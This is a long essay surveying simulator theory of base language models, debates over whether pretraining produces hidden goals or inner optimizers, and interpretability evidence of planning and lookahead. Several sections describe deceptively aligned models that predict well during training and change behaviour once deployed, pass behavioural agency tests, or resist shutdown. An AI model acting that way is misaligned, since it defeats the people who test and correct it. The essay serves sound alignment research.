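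The content of the training text matters too, because human writing records people who want opposite things and mostly pursue them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't steps toward anyone's goal. In porby's simplest example, a network learns to predict one player of chess and one of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the preference for losing pieces affects predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the effect, so the network has to make each preference conditional on the game. As the training set expands to include Go, then players of every strength, then novels, computer programs and experimental data, its contents have less and less in common.

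This argument depends on the training data being broad. porby accepts that a network trained to predict one person in all conditions would have preferences, because the person does. The argument is also weaker for ordinary web text than for a mixture of chess logs and physics data, because most human writers share some preferences, such as living over dying. But a network that reproduced this tendency exactly as often as real writers show it would just be predicting well. If the network had a preference of its own, it would have to show the tendency more often than real writers do, and log loss penalizes that excess.

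### What a preference costs

Suppose the training text includes many stories like the one about Linda and David, and that David gets the vice-president's post in half of them, with no earlier clue to which half. A network that predicts as well as possible gives his success a probability of 0.5. Its expected loss on that event is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. Now suppose the network "wants" David to win, in the sense that it assigns his success a probability of 0.9. He still wins only half the time, so the expected loss is

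$$-0.5\ln 0.9-0.5\ln 0.1\approx 0.05+1.15=1.20$$

The preference raises the average loss by about 0.51 nats each time the situation comes up. The same calculation works for any preference that shifts probabilities away from the true frequencies, and it doesn't depend on whether the network searches or what goals it has.

A mild preference adds much less to the loss. If the network gives David a probability of 0.6, the extra loss is 0.02 nats, and at 0.51 it is only 0.0002. Even the strong preference adds only about half a millionth of a nat to the average loss if it affects one token in a million. Training would still push against it on those tokens, but a network of limited size has many larger errors to correct. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence against a strong preference about common events, but poor evidence against a weak preference or one that rarely applies.

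It also has a sharper limit, because the penalty applies only to cases like those in training. A network that gave David a probability of 0.5 in every training story and 0.9 in a kind of text that never appeared there would not be penalized for the 0.9. This could happen by accident, if the network generalized oddly to unfamiliar text, and it would also happen if the network were deceptively aligned and could recognize when training was over.

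### One predictor, any character

The prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a network with no aim for the text can portray characters with any aim. Janus derived it from an older claim in AI safety, that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal, by adding that such agents can in principle be predicted. A strong predictor can portray a hopeless chess player, and must when the text is about one. It can also write events that go against its characters' interests. Ambitious villains in fiction often fall through their own pride, so a good continuation may describe a villain's plans in detail and then have them fail.

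Janus held that the loss can go down without the network or its characters becoming better at pursuing goals, because training rewards the network for predicting agents accurately, whether or not those agents succeed. By contrast, someone who expects inner optimizers would expect at least the network to become more of an optimizer as it improves.

The philosopher David Chalmers had reached a similar view by July 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. In his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), he wrote that the model did not look much like an agent. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or to an engine that can drive them, and suggested that perhaps people should look for agency in the systems it drives. Chalmers said GPT-3 seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text", which leaves open the possibility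 that completing text is itself a goal.

### Three things GPT should not do

Janus wanted to close that gap. The writer Gwern had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. To Janus this was like calling physics an agent that only cares about obeying the laws of physics. The description adds an actor that nobody has observed, and it also suggests behavior that pretraining gives no reason to expect. An agent that valued accurate prediction should, given the opportunity:

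- make text easier to predict, for example by generating more predictable text or by arranging to receive easier prompts;
- improve itself, so that it predicts better;
- resist shutdown, because a system that is off predicts nothing.

Janus expected GPT to do none of these on its own account, although a character in its text might do any of them.

The first behavior is the easiest to check. If real documents continue from some point equally often with a list of consecutive dates or a string of random characters, a plain predictor gives each kind of continuation a probability of 0.5. A model that steered toward predictable text would give the dates more than 0.5, because they are far easier to predict, and would incur the same kind of penalty as the network that favors David. A researcher could test for this by comparing the model's probabilities with the frequencies in real text. Resistance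 to shutdown is harder to interpret, because a base model that writes about an AI resisting shutdown may only be continuing a familiar kind of story.

All three are signs of one particular goal, prediction. Janus noted that if a network did somehow form preferences about consequences, there would be no strong reason to expect it to care about prediction rather than something else. A model that never favors easily predicted text could therefore still have another preference, such as one for David.

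### The condition in the theory

The essay's summary says that GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned." A network is inner-aligned if any objective it has matches the one it was trained on. An inner-aligned base model, if it optimizes anything, optimizes the accuracy of its predictions. Janus attached the same condition to the prediction orthogonality thesis and wrote that the thesis might fail without it.

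So the theory doesn't rule out mesa-optimization. A network might search internally for the best next-token prediction and still be a simulator, and Janus allows in another footnote that training could encourage this kind of inner process. A network might also have a mesa-objective about the world, but then it would not be a simulator in Janus's sense.

The condition makes the theory hard to refute. If someone found a base model with a hidden goal, Janus could answer that this model was not inner-aligned and that the theory never applied to it. Evidence could still refute the further claim that ordinary pretraining usually produces networks that meet the condition. The arguments about fixed documents, separate predictions and incompatible goals support that claim, but they concern what training rewards and don't establish what gradient descent finds.

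### What GPT-3 had already shown

Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, described some of the expected pattern well before the essay. She observed in the same 2020 collection as Chalmers that GPT-3 had no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts. It wrote as Sarah and praised science when the prompt began "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", but wrote as Bob and criticized science when the prompt introduced a Bob who thought science was nonsense. Askell attributed this to the training data having been written by many different people.

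By 2022 users had also seen characters with opposing goals appear in the same scene, then disappear when the scene changed. GPT-3's characters could plan, since the model could work out a smuggler's route, bribes and visa. Its apparent ability depended heavily on the prompt. One user got the right answer to a question by telling the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself, and researchers had raised scores on some tests by up to 30% just by reordering the worked examples in the prompt. A test result therefore measured how well GPT-3 did with a particular prompt, and it might do better with another.

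These observations are evidence against a crude version of the latent-agent framing, in which one personality shows through everything the model writes. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that the model is a skilled actor with its own aims, since such an actor would also become Sarah or Bob on request. The observations came mostly from people trying prompts and reporting what struck them, which is a good way to learn what a model can do but could easily miss a slight bias.

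Janus left open whether predictive models would acquire some other mesa-objective, what mechanism would produce one, how anyone could test for it, and how a model would behave on text far from its training data. Janus also asked whether a simulator trained only on data from a single reward-maximizing agent would still differ from an ordinary goal-seeking agent. This was a thought experiment for GPT-3, but it is closer to a practical question for base models whose midtraining includes many records of AI agents at work.

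### Nine things a language model might be

Four months after the essay, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treated the simulator as one hypothesis among several. Evan Hubinger had also led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, so the new paper connected the two lines of thought. It lists nine things that might be going on inside a capable language model and examines which could still be true as models approach human ability.

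The comparison relies on the idea of a "camera", which turns part of the world into data. The procedure that collects text from websites, filters it and splits it into tokens is a camera in this sense. On this view, a base model predicts what that camera will show next. An agent with another goal also needs a camera of sorts to measure its progress; for example, if its goal is to make paperclips, it has to count them.

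| Hypothesis | Kept for very capable models? | Reason, or what the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Loose collection of rules of thumb | No | Predicting people should take some optimization |
| Model of which tokens follow which | No | Good prediction requires a model of the world |
| Simulator that picks one human to imitate | No | What people write depends on their surroundings |
| Agent pursuing a stand-in such as good grammar | No | Real prediction eventually gives lower loss |
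| Agent minimizing its log loss | Yes | Outputs what it thinks the training set would contain |
| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Yes | May predict badly now to make later text easier |
| Deceptive agent seeking power | Yes | Predicts well in order to get through training |
| General inductor | Yes | Considers every computable source of its data |
| Predictive model with a fixed, physical camera | Yes | Predicts what would appear on certain websites in certain years |

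Hubinger and colleagues hoped for the possibility in the last row. The general inductor resembles Christiano's ideal predictor and shares its weakness, since it might infer that someone is simulating its data in order to manipulate it. The eliminations apply only to models that can handle other intellectual tasks at a human level or better, so we can learn little about GPT-3 from them. They are also quick, and nobody has shown that a very large collection of rules of thumb can't predict people well.

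The paper concludes that a practical, competent predictor would have to be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". To predict what will appear on a web forum tomorrow, a model can't simulate the entire world, so it has to decide which parts matter and spend its limited computation on those. The paper expresses the hope that the model's objective would be prediction. Even then the model might go wrong, for instance if it came to treat the outside world as one more resource for making predictions.

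### Is prediction a simple goal?

They are hopeful because prediction is a simple objective to align a network to. Arguments that training favors deception generally depend on the intended goal being complicated. In one version, the network picks up crude substitute goals early and understands the real goal before adopting it, which gives it a reason to pretend to have that goal. In another, training favors simple networks, and "pursue this simple long-term aim, and work out how to satisfy the trainers" takes fewer bits to specify than the intended goal.

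The gap could be large for a goal such as "satisfy human preferences", because even a network with a perfect model of the world would need many more bits to specify what counts as a human preference. It could be close to zero for prediction, because nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in modeling the world, which a deceptive network also has to do. Once a network has that model, specifying the goal of minimizing the loss takes very few extra bits.

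The camera, meaning the network's specification of which data source to predict, complicates this. The network could generalize in many ways from its training text to new cases, such as a page dated after its data ends. Hubinger and colleagues worried that "do whatever gains the most power" might be a shorter rule than a full specification of the source. But a deceptive network must also specify a camera for its own goal, so they thought the outcome would depend on which camera was simpler. They suggested collecting data as straightforwardly as possible to favor a network that only predicts.

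Knowing that it is a model in training helps a network predict text only a little at first, which should delay deception. Eventually such knowledge helps more, for example in predicting machine-learning papers or text written by AI systems. Pretraining doesn't reward long-term planning by the network, but predicting people requires machinery that can represent long-term plans, and gradient descent might repurpose it for the network's own planning. "Conditioning Predictive Models" considers this especially likely once reinforcement learning begins. The paper calls prediction the easiest known inner alignment problem, though it may still be hard.

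### Seventeen markers of agency

The paper's appendix proposes ways to test whether a model behaves like a coherent agent. In some tests, the tester asks the model directly about aims that would serve almost any goal: what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money or a larger network, and what goal it would give an AI it was building. In others, the tester offers the model a trade across time, such as being unhelpful now in exchange for being much more helpful later.

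The most useful test for simulator theory checks whether a model favors self-fulfilling prophecies. The tester tells the model that researchers will carry out whatever experiment it predicts they will do next, then asks it to predict the experiment and its result. A model that wanted its predictions to come true should favor simple experiments with obvious results. The tester then repeats the question but says that the researchers will ignore the answer. If the model no longer favors simple experiments, its preference for them was probably caused by being told that researchers would follow its prediction. The test comes close to measuring Janus's first behavior, and comparing the two conditions makes it more informative than asking a model whether it wants money.

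Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a pure predictor will score highly on these markers if the prompt leads it to portray an agent. They suggested comparing the scores with those of people, since a model much more agentic than any human is probably not just predicting a human, though it could be predicting something else. The markers measure only behavior, so a deceptively aligned model could pass them all. They therefore recommended the markers for spotting precursors of deception and warned against using them to certify its absence.

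### Goal agnosticism

porby gave the central claim of simulator theory a more exact form. A system is goal agnostic if it meets two requirements. Nobody can accurately describe it as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world, and a random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. The first requirement is close to what it means for a network to be goal-neutral. The second concerns the characters, and a goal-neutral network could fail it.

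The *FAQ* explains the need for both with a machine that has a two-position switch. One position runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the other runs DevilBot, which tries to produce the worst outcomes it can. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preference, because what it does depends on the switch, but it is still a terrible machine. In porby's illustration, a language model's prompt works like a switch with perhaps 10^500 positions, only one of which runs DevilBot. A random setting will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user might find it.

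porby also traced how a deceptive goal could get into a predictor. Training would first have to produce a general-purpose optimizer that most predictions relied on and that was very easy to point at a new target. It would have to become capable enough to understand that it was in training. Its target would then have to change from "predict this text" to some other aim, with prediction as a cover, so quickly that gradient descent could not push back along the way. Finally, the network would have to go on predicting just as well while doing a more complicated job. porby strongly doubted that training tends to produce such an optimizer, that the change could be fast enough and that it would cost nothing in accuracy.

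This argument is more persuasive than citing the log loss alone, because it lays out the steps that would have to fail. It is still a judgment about training that nobody has observed in that detail. porby also conceded that log loss alone isn't enough to rule out hidden goals. A network with a vast amount of computation between input and output might have room for goals that the loss doesn't affect, whereas in a present-day transformer anything irrelevant to prediction competes for limited space. For text far outside the training data, porby expected scattered instances of agent-like behavior, with no reason to expect a common goal among them.

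### Predictors, imitators and simulators

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by saying that GPTs are not simulators either. Some of its examples are hard to reconcile with any account in which the model simulates the writer. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. To predict the primes, a model reading from left to right has to factor the product, which it can't do when the primes are large. Repeating the writer's steps would not help, because the writer never had to factor the product.

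A critic of Janus's essay used similar cases to argue that the whole theory was mistaken. The critic accepted that a model probably does some simulating but thought much of what it does is plain problem-solving, and saw no reason why this training objective would favor simulation more than other objectives. Defenders replied that Janus had made no claim about what happens inside the network. In their reading, the simulation is the text evolving one token at a time, and the network is the rule that governs each step, however it computes that step. One commenter proposed calling base models "behavioral simulators", which reproduce the outputs of a process, rather than "procedural simulators", which reproduce its inner workings.

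The critic then asked why AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, isn't a simulator too, since it also steps through positions one at a time. A defender answered that AlphaZero plays the move it rates best whatever came before, so nobody can give it the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style. A base model takes its standard of play from the text so far, and that difference does predict behavior. Another participant suggested predicting a base model's output by asking what real process most likely produced the text so far, and what that process would write next. This rule gives a good first guess, but it sometimes fails. For example, no model will factor a huge number just because a mathematician in the text could have looked up the answer.

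Yudkowsky's objection defeats some conclusions that readers had drawn from the theory, such as that language models could never surpass the people they learned from, but it bears less on hidden goals. A network can solve problems that its characters can't and still have no preference about how the story ends. Scott Alexander offers both camps a caution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that a human is a predictor of the next sensation at the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor, and that this settles little about what either is like at other levels. The training task alone therefore can't prove that a network is only a predictor.

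### A demon in the simulator

In *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* (2023), Adam Scherlis challenged the theory's stated condition. Scherlis accepted that a language model portrays characters, then distinguished two ways in which a demon called Azazel, who wants ten trillion paperclips, might become involved. In the first, a prompt describes a friend named Joe who is uncannily good at a certain science, and the model infers that Joe is most likely Azazel in disguise. The network is predicting faithfully, and the problem is the character. In the second, Azazel is part of the network. Training finds a program that simulates him, shows him the text and outputs whatever he chooses. He predicts each token as well as he can until people rely on the model for important decisions, then starts steering the economy toward paperclips.

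Scherlis concludes that the simulator framing adds new problems about characters without removing the old one about the network. This is logically right and follows from Janus's own condition, but whether training would ever find Azazel is a separate question. One reply was that a program that just predicts text must be simpler than one that simulates a genius who decides to predict text for ulterior reasons. Scherlis had argued only that a demon might be simpler than an angel who wants to help, and that comparison leaves out a network that contains no agent.

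Other replies appealed to how transformers work. Gradient descent doesn't draw programs at random and keep the first that passes. The intermediate layers of a language model also appear to hold rough versions of the final prediction, one simple mathematical step away from the output, which leaves little room for a separate stage of deliberating about what to say. A defender of Scherlis's view answered that each layer might do some simulating and some translating, but agreed that the language models of the time could not run a general-purpose search there. One commenter on *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, who was optimistic about simulators, put more than 90% on training tending to produce mesa-optimization in some weak sense. The same commenter put 75% on it not tending to produce agentic mesa-optimizers in GPT-like models without later training, which leaves a 25% chance that it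 does.

### Is it all obvious?

Another complaint is that the theory offers nothing new. Janus partly agreed, writing in a later review that the essay mostly consisted of "obvious and uncontroversial things." One skeptical reader thought the theory explained little, because a believer can account for anything GPT-4 says by answering that it was simulating someone who would say it. A more favorable reviewer also found the essay obvious at first, but later found that having a word for the idea made it quicker to spot the common mistake of treating what a model does with one prompt as the character of the model.

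The skeptic is right that explaining outputs after the fact can't test simulator theory, because any output can be called a simulation of someone. The theory can be tested when it forecasts a pattern across many prompts, and it makes two such forecasts. First, the goals that a base model expresses should follow the context, as Sarah's and Bob's did, which researchers can test by varying the context. Second, once researchers account for what real documents of each kind contain, the model should show no remaining tendency toward any particular outcome. The second forecast isn't obvious from the log loss or from a clever conversation with GPT-3, and a single such tendency that persisted across stories, forms and forum posts would refute it.

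## Evidence of search and planning inside the network

Both framings allowed for optimization inside a network that only predicts. Researchers have since looked for it in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

Researchers can use a probe, a simple formula fitted to read some quantity off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read future numbers off its activations, although counting in twos takes no planning. Researchers get stronger evidence from interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, counts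 a place in the network as causally active only if replacing the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme shifts the output toward that rhyme.

### A regression inside the network

The clearest case of an optimizer that arose from predictive training comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of vectors instead of text. In the simplest version, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network could not memorize the matrix and had to infer it from the sequence so far. Training minimized the squared prediction error, which serves the same purpose for continuous numbers as log loss does for tokens.

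A statistician would solve this problem by regression, choosing the matrix Φ that best accounts for the steps already seen. The score to minimize is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the item at position *t*. The researchers proposed that a trained transformer does much the same in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its layers:

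1. The first layer uses attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions, to join each item to the one before it. This produces a small training set of inputs and answers.
2. Later layers improve Φ by gradient descent on $L_t$. Φ exists only in the activations, and the network's weights stay the same.
3. The network applies the improved Φ to the latest item and outputs the result as its prediction.

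A version with single numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, which gives the pairs 1→2 and 2→4. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes as follows.

| Steps taken | Φ | Score *L* | Prediction for the next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | 7 |
| Many | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified "linear" form of attention can carry out one such step. When they trained a one-layer network of this kind, it learned almost exactly that algorithm. They also tested standard transformers with three and seven attention layers. As the context grew, the errors of these networks fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps, respectively, of a faster variant of the algorithm. The match is more impressive because the researchers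 had tuned that variant to predict well, not to imitate the transformers.

They also compared their account with a simpler one, in which the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what followed it. Such copying needs sharply focused attention and gets much less accurate as the vectors get longer. With long enough vectors, however, the researchers could replace any attention layer after the first with a linear one and lose little accuracy, which is hard to explain if the later layers work by finding a single best match.

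They called the procedure mesa-optimization, after the 2019 paper, because it came from training rather than design. The name is fair, but the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and in the theoretical construction the layers compute the effect of the score's gradient without ever computing the score itself.

The objective is also very different from a goal about the world. $L_t$ measures how well a model of the sequence fits the items that have already appeared, and no choice of Φ can change those items. A network with the goal of producing large numbers would have to evaluate future items, and after 1, 2, 4 it might output 100, which $L_t$ does not reward. The fitted Φ also lasts only as long as the sequence, so it cannot carry a preference from one context to another.

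The inner objective can still cause errors on problems unlike those in training. After training, the researchers gave the networks ordinary regression problems in the form *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, in which each *x* determines only the *y* after it. The networks learned from the examples, but they kept pairing every item with its successor, including *y*₁ with the unrelated *x*₂. Their predictions were less accurate than they could have been, and at first got worse as more examples arrived. As in the maze with red doors, the networks kept using a procedure that suited training but not the new problems. But here the result was less accurate predictions, and the networks were not steering toward any outcome.

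Von Oswald and colleagues called their system a toy model and said more work was needed outside this controlled setting. Their experiment shows that next-step prediction can produce an inner optimizer, but their sequences lack the layered structure of language, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 contains one.

### An optimizer by design

The same paper introduced a "mesa-layer", which solves the regression outright instead of approaching the answer over many layers. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made the layer practical for training on large amounts of text. It minimizes

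$$\mathcal{L}_t(\Phi)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top})$$

The network computes two vectors that summarize each token, a key $k_{t'}$ and a value $v_{t'}$. Φ is the linear rule that best predicts values from keys. The factor ζ can give older tokens less weight, and the final term keeps Φ from growing too large. A standard equation solver finds the solution while the network runs and can take more steps on some sequences than on others.

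The researchers trained language models with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters. At each size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than several other recurrent models and a transformer with the same overall design, but transformers were better at recalling details from earlier in a text.

So an explicit optimizer can help a network predict real language. This fits the 2019 argument that search is useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining creates an optimizer, because the designers built this one in. It isn't a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, since programmers chose the form of its objective and training determines only what the keys and values contain. The objective is to fit the present context, and it has no term for anything that happens after the text.

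### Keeping track of a hidden process

Predicting well also requires estimating things that the text doesn't state, such as whether David intends to help Linda. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, a list η of the probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When token *x* arrives, the observer updates it by

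$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit is next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50% chance of being 0 after either sequence, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01" and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the observer saw "10". A predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two situations.

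Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of such processes. One process had three hidden states, and an ideal observer's possible beliefs about them form a fractal when plotted. A linear probe found the same fractal in the network's activations. It emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. A second process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely tracked distances between the beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They tracked distances between next-token probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31.

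Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the experiment closer to language. A base model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote about 100 million tokens of text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, chosen by a random process that moved around a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere instead of moving around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score came from recognizing the eight styles that the directions produced, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how one style led to the next.

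Larger models can track the hidden states of processes that are new to them, using only the data in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. Probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with another, the model's predictions moved toward those implied by the new belief, while a random belief had no such effect. They chose processes with low randomness and distinctive patterns of belief, so the result may not hold for other processes. The study also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

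Updating a belief is inference and doesn't involve comparing plans. The results fit simulator theory well because they show that networks represent which process might be producing their input. But they aren't evidence against a hidden agent, since an agent would also need accurate beliefs.

### Preparing for later tokens

A transformer can reuse what it computed at earlier tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether it computes some of this material specifically for later use. They distinguished pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one token that is useless there but will help later, from breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones.

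Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks, in which errors at later tokens could not adjust earlier calculations, so each calculation served only its own prediction. They first used an artificial task in which the correct output was sometimes the sum of a function applied to each of the previous ten inputs. Ordinary networks computed the function as each input arrived and stored the result. In one version of the task, ordinary networks had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

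Ordinary text required much less preparation for future tokens. The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's smallest design, about 124 million parameters, from scratch on text. The normal network reached a loss of 3.28. The myopic network, which was trained without any pressure to prepare for future tokens, reached 3.40, and a third network that could not use earlier tokens at all reached only 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context.

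Another comparison measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the current one. A network that could concentrate on the current token, using stored calculations from a normal network, reached a loss of 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the normal network's. The normal network thus predicts the current token slightly less well to help with later ones. This tradeoff is real, but it concerns only how the network uses its capacity, not what the text will say.

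Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues compared normal and myopic training in Pythia base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from the published weights because their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so the comparison measures how well pretrained networks adapt to myopic training.

Two later studies suggest that the amount of preparation depends on the task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2 and found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features that served the immediate prediction, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained on an artificial grammar mainly encoded information about the next few tokens, while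 those trained to find paths also encoded tokens much further ahead. Path-finding benefits from computing the route before the first step, whereas the next word of a sentence often depends on nearby words.

### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a case of lookahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The prompt gave the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already contained components that the researchers identified with "rabbit", and the line it wrote compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. When they suppressed those components, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle to fit. They could also make it end the line with "green", which didn't rhyme,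 by inserting a component for that word.

This evidence came from a few examples in one closed, post-trained model. Maar and colleagues repeated the test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using both base and post-trained versions where both existed. They averaged each model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of a new first line and let the model continue.

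Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line ending in "wing" with one ending in "sing". After the researchers steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst, including the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Post-trained models rhymed better than their base versions, but holding a rhyme in advance did not depend on post-training.

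The planned word also appears to shape the words before it. Maar and colleagues took the second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what was left. Even without the first line, every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this, since a line about birds makes "sing" likely whether or not it has to rhyme. Steering is a better control because the first line stays the same while the target changes, and the intermediate words changed in these tests too.

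Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter standard to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all of them post-trained. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it to produce both that word and a context that allows it. Their simplest test asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

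In the larger models, the researchers found features that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making such features five times stronger raised the probability of "an". To test whether "accountant" simply pushes up "an" by association, the researchers froze all the other features. The effect became much weaker, so the planned noun was working largely through intermediate steps.

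Their couplet results were less impressive. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom used it to shape the line. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' claim that such planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. Different methods probably explain some of the conflict. Adding an amplified signal shows that a model can write toward a rhyme, while tracing the model's own features tests how often it does so unaided. There is therefore good evidence that base models anticipate rhymes, but weaker evidence that they arrange whole lines around them.

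### Lookahead in a chess network

Chess provides better evidence of a network working through future moves. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board like a token. Leela's developers had trained it to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of the program.

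The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position that called for a different first move. Doing this in one layer, at the square where the player's second move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

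They also found a path by which information about the later move reached the earlier one. One number in an attention layer controlled how much the first move's square drew on the later move's square. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, even though it is one of about 1.5 million such numbers the network computes. A probe predicted the square of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

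Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several move sequences and handles positions up to seven moves ahead. Of the work covered here, these two studies come closest to the search that the 2019 paper anticipated.

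Even so, the search doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which middle layers of the same network had the right answer and the final output did not. The lookahead was working normally, but later layers shifted the output toward safer moves, often instead of a winning sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Finding search inside a network therefore isn't enough to establish what goal its output will serve.

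Leela is also a poor stand-in for a base model. Its training data came from a program that always played to win, so predicting that program well means predicting winning moves. Leela is therefore close to the case Janus asked about, a simulator trained on a single goal-seeking agent, whereas base models are trained on text by many people with conflicting goals.

### How far the 2020 forecast was right

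Maxwell's forecast that next-token training would reward lookahead has partly held up. Base models anticipate rhymes, transformers pre-compute information for later tokens when it helps, and both abilities tend to improve with model size. His skeptics were also right that looking far ahead does little to help predict most ordinary prose, as the small gap between normal and myopic GPT-2 suggests. There is less evidence for the specific mechanism he imagined. The rhyme and article experiments found representations of a likely target word, but no sign of the ranked list of scored continuations that beam search would keep. They also found no single general planner that a model could redirect from poems to unrequested plans.

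Lookahead of this kind doesn't imply an independent objective, because predictors and planners both have to consider the future. They use it differently. A predictor adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with each possible next token, as in the objection that an optimal predictor gains nothing from lookahead. A planner instead picks the token *w* whose continuations *y* have the best expected value, by some measure *U*, given the text so far, *c*:

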